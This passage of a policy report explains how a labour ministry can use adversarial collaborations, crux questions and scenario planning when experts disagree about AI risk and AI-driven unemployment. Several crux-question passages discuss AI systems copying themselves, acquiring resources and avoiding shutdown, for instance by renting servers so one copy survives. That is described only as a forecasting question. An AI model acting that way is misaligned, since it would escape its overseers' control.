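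A ministry that runs such a project should also collect forecasts at the start and end from a few similar experts who are not taking part. If their forecasts change as much as the participants' do, the change came from the news and the discussion had little effect.

### Why nobody changed sides

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the gap. One is that the two sides had not understood each other. They think this is unlikely, because after eight weeks each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because they never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and so did not fully complete the step in which each side accepts the other's summary. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's overview of the project also noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's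 arguments, that survival requires many things to go right.

The omission matters because the two framings lead to very different numbers. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. A concerned expert who gives each step a 75% chance gets 24% overall, and a sceptic who gives each step 25% gets 0.1%, almost exactly the two groups' starting medians. Suppose instead that survival requires five steps. At 75% each, humanity has only a 24% chance of surviving. Someone who has never considered the second list may be confident because of the framing rather than the evidence.

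The same arithmetic means that a good argument can have almost no effect on the overall forecast. If the sceptic is persuaded to raise one of the five steps from 25% to 40%, the overall forecast goes from 0.10% to 0.16%. An official who looks only at the overall forecast would miss this change of mind, which is a reason to ask for the probability of each step as well.

The camps may also disagree because they expect different things in the next few years. This explains little of the gap, since the answer to the best question the participants found would be expected to close only about 5% of it by 2030.

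Longer-term expectations account for more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

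The groups came closest when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The agreement is weaker than these medians suggest. The question changed both the period and the outcomes, so nobody can tell which change did more to narrow the gap. The timing of the risk also matters to a government. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about two points of it would fall before 2100, whereas the concerned group puts most of its 40% there. Still, the sceptics' 30% means that few of them regard the subject as silly. One of them argued that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Those figures are roughly the two groups' medians for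 that event by 2100, which were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group.

The last of the four explanations is that the camps have different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's overview thought this might be a side effect of the debate, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a warning sign. Testing the same people on an unrelated dispute would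 show whether the difference is a general habit of mind.

An essay in Asterisk attributes the dispute over growth to weak arguments and different starting beliefs, which may also explain the dispute over catastrophe. It describes a recent model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth passes 20% a year and keeps accelerating under some assumptions about AI but stays ordinary under others. Readers who already believe either set of assumptions will find the model convincing. The essay's writer took part in a 2023 debate on explosive growth (Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*) and reports that the two sides are still exchanging the same arguments about bottlenecks and the limits of intelligence. The essay acknowledges that calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade is somewhat circular, so its writer examines the arguments themselves.

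With 11 people on each side, one or two changes of mind can move a median. The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, and most of them also had a public or professional commitment to their view, which probably made them less likely to change their minds. A panel that included people with estimates of 2% and 5% might have moved more, but it would have been less useful for learning why the extremes disagree.

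The explanation that best fits the other collaborations is that the AI camps had nothing to test. Killingsworth and Kahneman could reanalyse data they already had, and the researchers in the dispute over minority faces could run an experiment. The participants in the AI project could only argue about 2100. The consciousness case shows that a test doesn't guarantee agreement, but nobody has yet produced much agreement on AI risk without one. The economic dispute may be easier to resolve. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the differences to three assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that researchers can already check. The ministry's study of laid-off workers is a test of this kind.

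### Opponents who wrote a joint statement

Adversaries can also skip the test and write down what they already agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect superintelligence within a decade or so. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Members of the two teams had debated several times, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". In July 2025, some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

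Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, lists 11 points of agreement. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, which the others edited until they thought it represented their views. Two of the points are conditional forecasts. The first is that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. The second is that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and how soon such systems will exist. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI could only come from a long period of real-world feedback, which would limit the pace.

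They agree on a fair amount of policy too. All five consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, unsolved, and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They agree that current systems should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check developers' systems, whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and governments should hire people who can follow the technology. They also agree that very rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if a company kept it secret, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

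Economists can disagree in a similar way. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who expects much larger productivity gains, "actually agree on many things".

A shared forecast can still be wrong, as superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI progress were in the 2022 tournament. The agreed policies are more robust because each side supports them for its own reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor can support audits because they expect accidents and misuse, and the other three can support them because they fear losing control of a superintelligence. If either view turns out to be wrong, the other side's reason for audits still holds.

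### What a ministry gets for its money

If the median hours are typical, the 2023 project took about 1,200 hours of participants' time. At $100 an hour, the rate the institute paid experts in its later survey of economists, that would cost about $120,000, plus the moderators' salaries. A government that paid for the project would have learned that the discussion had not narrowed the disagreement and that another round was unlikely to, so it could stop waiting for the experts to agree. It would also have had a summary of each side's case that the other side had helped to check, and a clearer idea of what the dispute was about.

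For the labour ministry, a full collaboration would cost more, because it involves collecting data, and it would take over a year. If the minister has to decide on job-centre capacity within six months, the results will come too late. A two-day workshop and a joint statement would be quicker, and might be enough to show which measures both camps already support, such as better statistics on people who lose their jobs to AI.

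Officials may mistake the agreed list in a joint statement for the whole agenda. The 11 points do not include slowing AI development, which many people in the concerned camp consider the most urgent measure. A ministry that acted only on what both sides had signed would give each camp a veto, and on slowing development the veto favours the side that wants to carry on as before. The statement should therefore also list the measures that only one camp supports, with that camp's reasons.

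## Finding the questions that would change minds

Both camps agreed in advance that the ministry's study of laid-off workers would matter. The study addressed a crux, which is a question whose answer would change what at least one side believes about the main dispute. Most questions that experts argue about are not cruxes. For example, a sceptical and a concerned expert could argue about whether chatbots really understand language, but the answer would not change either expert's unemployment forecast. An official can look for cruxes through conversation or by scoring candidate questions.

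### The double crux conversation

The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, taught a method called "double crux" for two people to find a question that is a crux for both of them. Duncan Sabien described it in 2017. The pair first turn their disagreement into a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, such as "unemployment will pass 8% in 2030". Each person then lists the beliefs behind their answer and asks of each belief, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind about the claim?"

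Most beliefs fail this test. The concerned expert may believe that AI companies' revenues will keep doubling, but would still expect mass unemployment if they didn't. The same expert believes that most people who lose office jobs to AI will be out of work a year later, and would drop the unemployment forecast if that were false. If the sceptic would accept the forecast on learning that this belief was true, the two have found a double crux. They can stop arguing about unemployment and find out how quickly laid-off workers get new jobs.

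The conversation requires few resources, but it treats a crux as all or nothing, when most evidence only shifts a forecast a little. It also doesn't account for how likely each answer is. If one answer to a question would overturn someone's view, but that person is 99.9% sure of the other answer, the question is not worth much of an official's time.

### Value of information

For their 2023 project on AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how good each question was as a crux, meaning how much its answer would change a person's forecast. The data, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, contain three numbers for each person and question: the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, the chance that the crux question resolves "yes", and the chance of catastrophe if it does. One sceptic gave 3%, 15% and 3% for a question about AI-driven cyberattacks.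 The last number equals the first, so the answer would not change that person's forecast.

The chance of catastrophe if the answer is "no" follows from the other three:

P(U if no) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U if yes)) / (1 − P(C))

Here U is the ultimate question, catastrophe by 2100, and C is the crux. The value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer to C is expected to move one person's forecast of U. To measure the distance between a new forecast x and an old forecast y, Rosenberg and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

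D(x, y) = x × log(x / y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x) / (1 − y))

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if yes), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U if no), P(U))

Logarithms are base 10. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. D is the average improvement in that score from switching from y to x if x is right.

The most informative question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Its VOI depends only on the person's current forecast, and is 0.244 for someone at 25%, 0.024 for someone at 1% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. Because this maximum differs so much between people, Rosenberg and colleagues also report each question's VOI as a share of it.

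The best cruxes of two illustrative participants are about as informative as those of the median person in each camp. Each participant thinks their crux is 20% likely to resolve "yes".

| | Risk now | If yes | If no | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.0127 | 5% |
| Sceptical participant | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0023 | 9% |

### Why a good crux can leave the gap unchanged

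Suppose these two people faced the same question, such as whether evaluators will catch a dangerous AI system and shut it down by 2030. A "yes" might reassure the concerned participant that safeguards work and alarm the sceptic, who had doubted that such a system would exist. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 2.8 after a "yes" and widen to 29.3 after a "no". Since both think "yes" is 20% likely, the gap they should expect is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as now.

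The same thing happens with any question that both people think equally likely to resolve "yes". Call that shared probability q. The concerned person's forecast is a now, a₁ after a "yes" and a₀ after a "no". The sceptic's are b, b₁ and b₀. Each person's current forecast has to equal the average of their two possible future ones:

a = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

b = q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

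a − b = q × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q) × (a₀ − b₀)

The left side is the gap today, and the right side is the average gap after the answer, as long as the concerned participant stays above the sceptic either way. If one answer would reverse their order, the average gap is wider than the gap today. Suppose a "yes" would lower the concerned participant to 2%, below the sceptic's 3.37%, and a "no" would raise them to 30.75%. The average gap is then about 24.5 points.

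A crux can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, which the first thinks is 1% likely and the second 44%. Either answer would bring their estimates of extinction risk almost completely together.

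### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. It needs a single probability for the crux even when the two people disagree about it, and Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds, one of the pooling formulas described earlier. Call this probability g. They measure the disagreement between forecasts a and b by adding the divergence in both directions, which simplifies to the gap in probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the odds:

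J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

VOD = J now − (g × J if yes + (1 − g) × J if no)

A positive VOD means that the two people should expect to disagree less, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more. For the two illustrative participants, J is 0.364 now, 0.008 after a "yes" and 0.589 after a "no". The VOD is about −0.11, so on this measure they should expect to move apart, although their expected gap in percentage points stays at 24. A "no" lowers the sceptic's estimate from 1% to 0.41%, which is a tiny change in points but cuts the estimate by more than half.

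Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. That makes sense for studying how people reason, but an official weighing costs against expected harm should also look at the change in percentage points.

The project's best converging crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table illustrates the two measures with the forecasts of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the pair with the median result.

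| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The pooled chance of a "yes" is 22.2%, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, about one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which is the source of the project's headline figure of 5%.

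Even this small gain depends on the pooled probability. If the concerned participant's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If the sceptic's 15% is right, it falls to 20.9. The convergence comes entirely from the "no" answer, since a "yes" would push this pair further apart.

### What the camps' cruxes were

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the staff turned the most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, 33 in all. The staff developed four questions further, and participants spent about an hour on each. The table shows how informative some of the questions were to the median member of each camp, as a share of the maximum.

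| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers declare war and stay at war for a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will METR or a similar group find the dangerous abilities described above? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
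| Will top superforecasters think that technology able to cause human extinction is at least 90% likely to exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will US growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0% | 0% |

Each camp's best question was whether people it trusts would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret this as a belief about evidence, because if trusted colleagues changed their minds by 2030, something must have persuaded them. That interpretation is reasonable, but the question gives an official nothing to investigate. It also divides the camps. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with that person would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

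The other top questions barely overlapped. The concerned group wanted to know whether anyone would solve alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power in practice and whether anything could kill everyone. Answering one group's main questions would therefore do little to persuade the other.

Questions about near-term economic effects scored poorly. More than half of each camp thought that US growth of 4% had no bearing on catastrophe, partly because growth had been that fast in the late 1990s. A question about explosive growth, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070, scored much higher for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum. The median concerned participant thought such growth 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of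 the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some argued that it would show that people can control powerful AI, others that dangerous AI was coming. Officials can't treat growth figures as evidence about catastrophe until experts agree on whether fast growth is a sign of higher or lower risk.

A further test of a question is whether any answer to it would change a decision. In the earlier example, a safety rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%. Only one of the 37 questions had an answer that would move either camp's median forecast across that line. If a panel of experts agreed by 2030 that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2%. Both camps gave such an agreement a 5% chance. No answer would raise the median sceptic's forecast above 1.3%. The METR question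 could close 5% of the disagreement without changing either camp's advice.

These rankings rest on 11 people per camp. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the samples at random to test how much the order depended on chance, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Most of the sceptics' ranking was noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds beat each rival question in about three-quarters of the samples. Ten-minute forecasts also proved unreliable. When the concerned group first considered a question about two AI disasters of increasing size, the median member said that a "yes" would put the risk at 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate.

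### How the questions look in late 2026

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but they can resolve "yes" sooner. One asked whether an AI system would solve the Collatz conjecture or any unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem, all famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2023, the median concerned participant had put the chance of a "yes" at 10%, half the median sceptic's 20%.

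The participants' own forecasts imply that the result should hardly affect the dispute. The median concerned participant had put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't, and the median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. However, people may not update as they said they would. In the same project, concerned participants often said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but a few then lowered them substantially when politicians began to take notice.

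The METR question, by contrast, could resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end of 2030. The expected convergence depends on a "no", so a government waiting for it would have to wait four more years.

### Better ways to generate cruxes

The institute also ran a project called conditional trees, in which researchers interviewed AI experts about which events would most change the outlook. They arranged questions about these events in a tree, where each branch assumes that the events before it have happened. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The tree questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This suggests that it is worthwhile to ask experts which events would change the outlook. But the sample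 of forecasters was small, and the popular questions are a weak comparison because they weren't necessarily written to inform forecasts of extinction.

Language models can now write hundreds of cruxes, although not yet very good ones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. It gave eight models recent news and asked each for a crux that would resolve within a given 30-day period. It scored each crux by how far the market price moved around the moment of resolution, using the same divergence but with base-2 logarithms, so the scores are in bits.

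The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, while picking a moment at random scored 0.007. From a starting price of 50%, these would be moves to about 57% and 55%. Only three models beat the random choice by a statistically significant margin. The test only works for models whose training ended before the events, so it leaves out the newest ones. The models had less trouble writing questions that could be resolved, and even the weakest did so at least 86% of the time.

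Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether language models can predict what their own forecasts depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, then compared every pair of forecasts for a game to find the cruxes, meaning factual questions on which the two forecasts took different sides. Separately, they asked the models to predict these cruxes from the same scouting reports. They then grouped all the cruxes for each game by meaning. Of these groups, 13.4% contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random.

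For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted a disagreement about free throws. One actual disagreement was about how many times Iowa State had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game. The forecasts in the main test came from a small model, and nobody has shown that human experts are equally poor at predicting where they will disagree. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, however little it would move the forecast. Still, the finding gives an official a reason to compare experts' written reasons as well as ask them what would change their minds. Pairing every sceptic on the ministry's panel with every concerned expert gives 96 pairs of written reasons. A language model could compare all of them in an afternoon, and the experts could then strike out the differences that don't matter.

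### Writing and testing crux questions

Small differences in a crux question's resolution criteria matter a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model in Dai and colleagues' test asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits on the arrests but by only 0.002 bits on the charges four days later, because traders had already reacted to the arrests. An official should therefore ask about the earliest event that would provide the information. Questions about actions also tend to be better than questions about announcements. GPT-5.4 often wrote cruxes about public statements, which moved the market but did little to help other models forecast the final outcome.

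Each expert then gives the three numbers, and officials check them for consistency, as with any conditional forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 answers, about 2%, because the numbers contradicted each other. Asking experts for the "no" forecast as well is safer than calculating it from the other three numbers, because a small slip in any of them would produce a forecast the expert doesn't hold.

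The target question is whether unemployment will pass 8% in 2030. The ministry tests its own question, "Will fewer than half of the 400 laid-off workers have a new job a year later?"

| | Chance of a "yes" | Passing 8%: now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical camp | 10% | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Concerned camp | 80% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Gap in points | | 65 | 61 | 46 |

The pooled chance of a "yes" is 40%, so the expected gap between the camps once the answer is known is 0.4 × 61 + 0.6 × 46 = 52 points, a fifth less than now. This question is a much better crux than any in the AI risk project, because the camps disagree sharply about the answer and either result would bring them closer.

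The answer still might not settle the policy. Seventeen of the 20 experts would pay for extra job-centre capacity if the chance of passing 8% were 30%, but a "yes" leaves the sceptics at 14% and a "no" leaves the concerned camp at 50%. The sceptics stay low because they think there is only a 25% chance that AI will be able to do whole office jobs by 2030. If it can, and laid-off workers struggle to find new jobs, they put the chance of passing 8% at 56%, and 25% × 56% = 14%. Officials therefore need the capability tests as well, and should ask for forecasts that assume a particular result on each question. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, so their figures don't show how far several cruxes together might have moved the camps. A tree of two or three questions is enough to measure that.

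### Questions to discard

Officials should drop a question if the experts disagree about what a "yes" would mean. For a "yes", the METR question required AI systems to avoid being switched off "in the wild". This could mean renting servers from several companies so that one copy survives when another goes down, or breaking into secure data centres, which is far harder. A sceptic may imagine the first while a concerned expert imagines the second. One remedy is to describe two or three concrete cases and ask the experts which would count.

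Questions about policies can mislead too, because a forecast that assumes a policy is adopted also reflects whatever else would be true if it were. An expert who says that new AI regulation would raise their estimate of the risk may mean that only alarming events would lead a government to regulate. An official who wants to know whether the expert thinks regulation is harmful should ask that separately.

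Tiny probabilities cause a different problem, because they make almost every crux look worthless to the people who hold them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Officials can choose a less extreme target, such as an AI-caused disaster that kills 10,000 people, on which the sceptic's forecast has room to move. They should also keep a separate list of unlikely events that would alarm a camp if they happened, since these can serve as warning signs even though questions about them have little expected value. For example, the median sceptic thought there was only a 0.25% chance of two escalating AI disasters by 2030, but said that two such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk thirteenfold.

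Some questions resolve too early to provide much evidence about the dispute. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, so seven uneventful years would fit their view, and most of the concerned participants could accept them too. Rewording a 2030 question can't fix this. Officials can instead ask whether an intermediate step will happen by a date when one camp expects it to have happened and the other doesn't. If no such date falls before the minister's decision, further searching for cruxes will not help in time.

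## Planning with several scenarios

The minister has to decide on job-centre capacity within six months, but the study of 400 laid-off workers will take more than a year. Scenario planning suits this position because officials can use it without first finding out which camp is right. A scenario is an internally consistent description of a future, used for planning without claiming that it is the most likely one. Officials write several scenarios and work out how each policy would do in each.

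When a panel is split, scenario planning treats each camp's forecast as a future to prepare for. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes what often happens otherwise. One camp sees AI as a normal technology and the other as a "great displacer", each dismisses the other's predictions as unserious, and the policy debate gets stuck on familiar choices such as retraining or a universal basic income. In a scenario exercise, neither camp has to concede, so a sceptic who thinks mass unemployment very unlikely can still help a ministry work out how job centres would handle it.

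McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, and Amodei, its chief executive, sound far apart on jobs, as Lichtenberg reported. But McCrory co-wrote the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, and unemployment in the extreme one reaches the range that Amodei had warned about. McCrory could help describe that future without having to think it likely.

### Building scenarios for the ministry

Officials start by specifying the decision and the date. The ministry asks how much job-centre capacity to pay for now so that it is ready by 2030, because "What will AI do to jobs?" is too broad to plan around. The drafters then know what each scenario has to include, above all the number of people who will need help.

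Next, both camps list the forces that could change that number: what AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, how quickly laid-off workers find jobs, whether pay falls, how many people retire, and whether there is a recession. Each panelist then scores every force from 1 to 5 twice, once for its effect on the number of claimants and once for how uncertain it is. Ageing matters, but demographers can forecast it fairly well, so it takes the same value in every scenario. The scenarios should differ on the forces that score high on both. The panel has already found two such forces, whether AI will be able to do most whole office jobs by 2030 and how quickly the people it displaces will find other work.

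Combining two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, gives four futures. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* does this with AI progress and the development of workers' skills. In the ministry's case, both camps expect 4% unemployment if AI can't do whole jobs, so two of the four combinations are nearly the same and three futures remain.

Drafters then fill in each future and check that its parts fit together. They should also look for an outcome that neither camp mentioned. Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario with the same AI but different assumptions about how quickly office workers' pay adjusts. With very rigid pay, unemployment reaches 15.2%. With fully flexible pay it is 3.1%, but office workers earn 42% less than they would without AI. A ministry that looked only at unemployment would miss that loss of pay, so it adds a fourth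 scenario in which pay falls.

| Scenario | Can AI do most whole office jobs? | What happens to displaced workers | Unemployment in 2030 | Extra people out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI falls short | No | There are few of them | 4% | 0 |
| Quick rehiring | Yes | Most have a new job within a year | 6% | 600,000 |
| Slow rehiring | Yes | Most are still looking after a year | 14% | 3 million |
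| Pay falls | Yes | Most soon take much worse-paid jobs | 4% | 0 |

The table uses the camps' conditional forecasts, because planning for their overall forecasts of 4.5% and 12% would repeat the mistake of planning for the panel's mean.

The last step is to test each policy in each scenario. Current capacity is enough in three of the four scenarios, but with slow rehiring the job centres turn away 1.8 million people. Permanent centres for 3 million extra claimants would cope with slow rehiring but stand mostly empty in the other scenarios. A standby plan, with trained reserve staff and buildings the ministry can open within months, costs less than permanent centres but fails if nobody notices the layoffs in time. None of these helps anyone in the "pay falls" scenario, so the ministry adds wage insurance, which covers part of the loss when someone has to take a worse-paid job. The ministry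 can then compare the costs in a regret table, which the next section explains.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate 11 economic policies partly by how well they hold up across scenarios. This test works only if the scenarios don't already include the policy being tested. For this reason, the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assume that the British government doesn't intervene. If the slow-rehiring scenario already included a large retraining programme, the ministry couldn't tell what the programme would achieve.

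### How the main exercises chose their futures

The UK's scenario exercise is the most elaborate. More than 70 experts helped the Government Office for Science identify five uncertainties for its first set of scenarios in 2023. Officials described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and the experts voted to choose five. The 2026 edition keeps the framework, with six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5. The table gives three of the six uncertainties.

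| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Large layoffs in exposed sectors, but most people find other work |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Stable unemployment and many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
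| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment higher than in a recession |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and firms use AI mainly to produce more. In the second, firms automate most remote work, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. An official with a split panel needs to separate disagreement about AI's effects from disagreement about its capability, and comparing these scenarios does that.

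The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, varied only the pace of AI progress in its scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe progress that stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judge all four plausible. The Northlines reported that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace. The four rates of progress are a good starting point for the capability half of a labour ministry's scenarios, but the ministry can't work out from them how many people will lose their jobs.

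The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* builds partly on the OECD's work. The non-profit and the Windfall Trust planned a two-day workshop in Washington in July 2026 for people from unions, industry and civil society. Participants were to imagine living in two versions of 2030, then work backwards to what they would need to start in 2026. In the "Fast" version, AI and robotics destroy jobs faster than new ones appear. In the "Slow" version, AI progress slows, but insecure contract work and unstable incomes spread without the rise in headline unemployment that would normally prompt a government to act.

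"Slow" would be a useful addition to the ministry's set for the same reason as "pay falls". But workers do badly in both versions. An expert who thinks AI will mostly make workers more productive, as in the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, has no scenario in which to test the recommendations. A set of only two scenarios can easily leave out a group of experts.

Korinek and colleagues calculated their scenarios with an economic model instead of choosing them in a workshop. Growth in 2030 is 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI. Building a model requires stating every assumption, and anyone who dislikes one can change it and see the result. A model also leaves out whatever its equations don't cover, which here includes business cycles, policy responses and catastrophes. According to Anthropic's *What will our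 economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme case was closer to a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.

The research organisation RAND runs two-hour tabletop games, called "Infinite Potential" exercises, in which players respond to a crisis. Girven, who helps run them, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26 sessions, run between April 2025 and May 2026, about an economic crisis and its effects on business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. This agreement is evidence about safety nets but not about how likely AGI is, because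 the players had to accept the crisis in order to play.

### Whether any decision changed

So far these exercises have mostly influenced other documents. The OECD's scenarios fed into the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Washington workshop. The Partnership on AI promised a detailed report on the scenarios in the autumn and recommendations by the end of the year, focusing on "no-regrets" actions that make sense in either future. It says its 2023 guidelines influenced principles the US Department of Labor issued in 2024. That suggests a plausible route to governments, but the guidelines came before the scenario work. Anthropic plans to use its model to choose which research to fund and which policies to propose. RAND published its players' recommendations only in November 2026.

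The UK's scenarios have the best claim to have reached policymakers. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used them to stress-test policies and regularly ask for them. In its worked example, the health department adapted three of the scenarios, interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about them, and used the results to look for weaknesses in its strategy. The example describes how officials carried out the exercise but doesn't identify any policy that changed as a result.

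The scenarios may still have had an effect. Most of the exercises are less than a year old, and policies change for many reasons at once. The labour ministry could get better evidence with little effort by writing down its preferred policy and budget before the exercise and comparing them with what it chooses afterwards.

### How the UK's first set aged

The UK's second edition includes an annex that compares the new scenarios with those of 2023. Officials kept all five uncertainties and separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment.

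The scenario narratives held up less well. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the drafters no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West", in which powerful systems spread widely and criminals exploit them, became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. It had represented continued progress and now represents a slowdown. Meanwhile, according to the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

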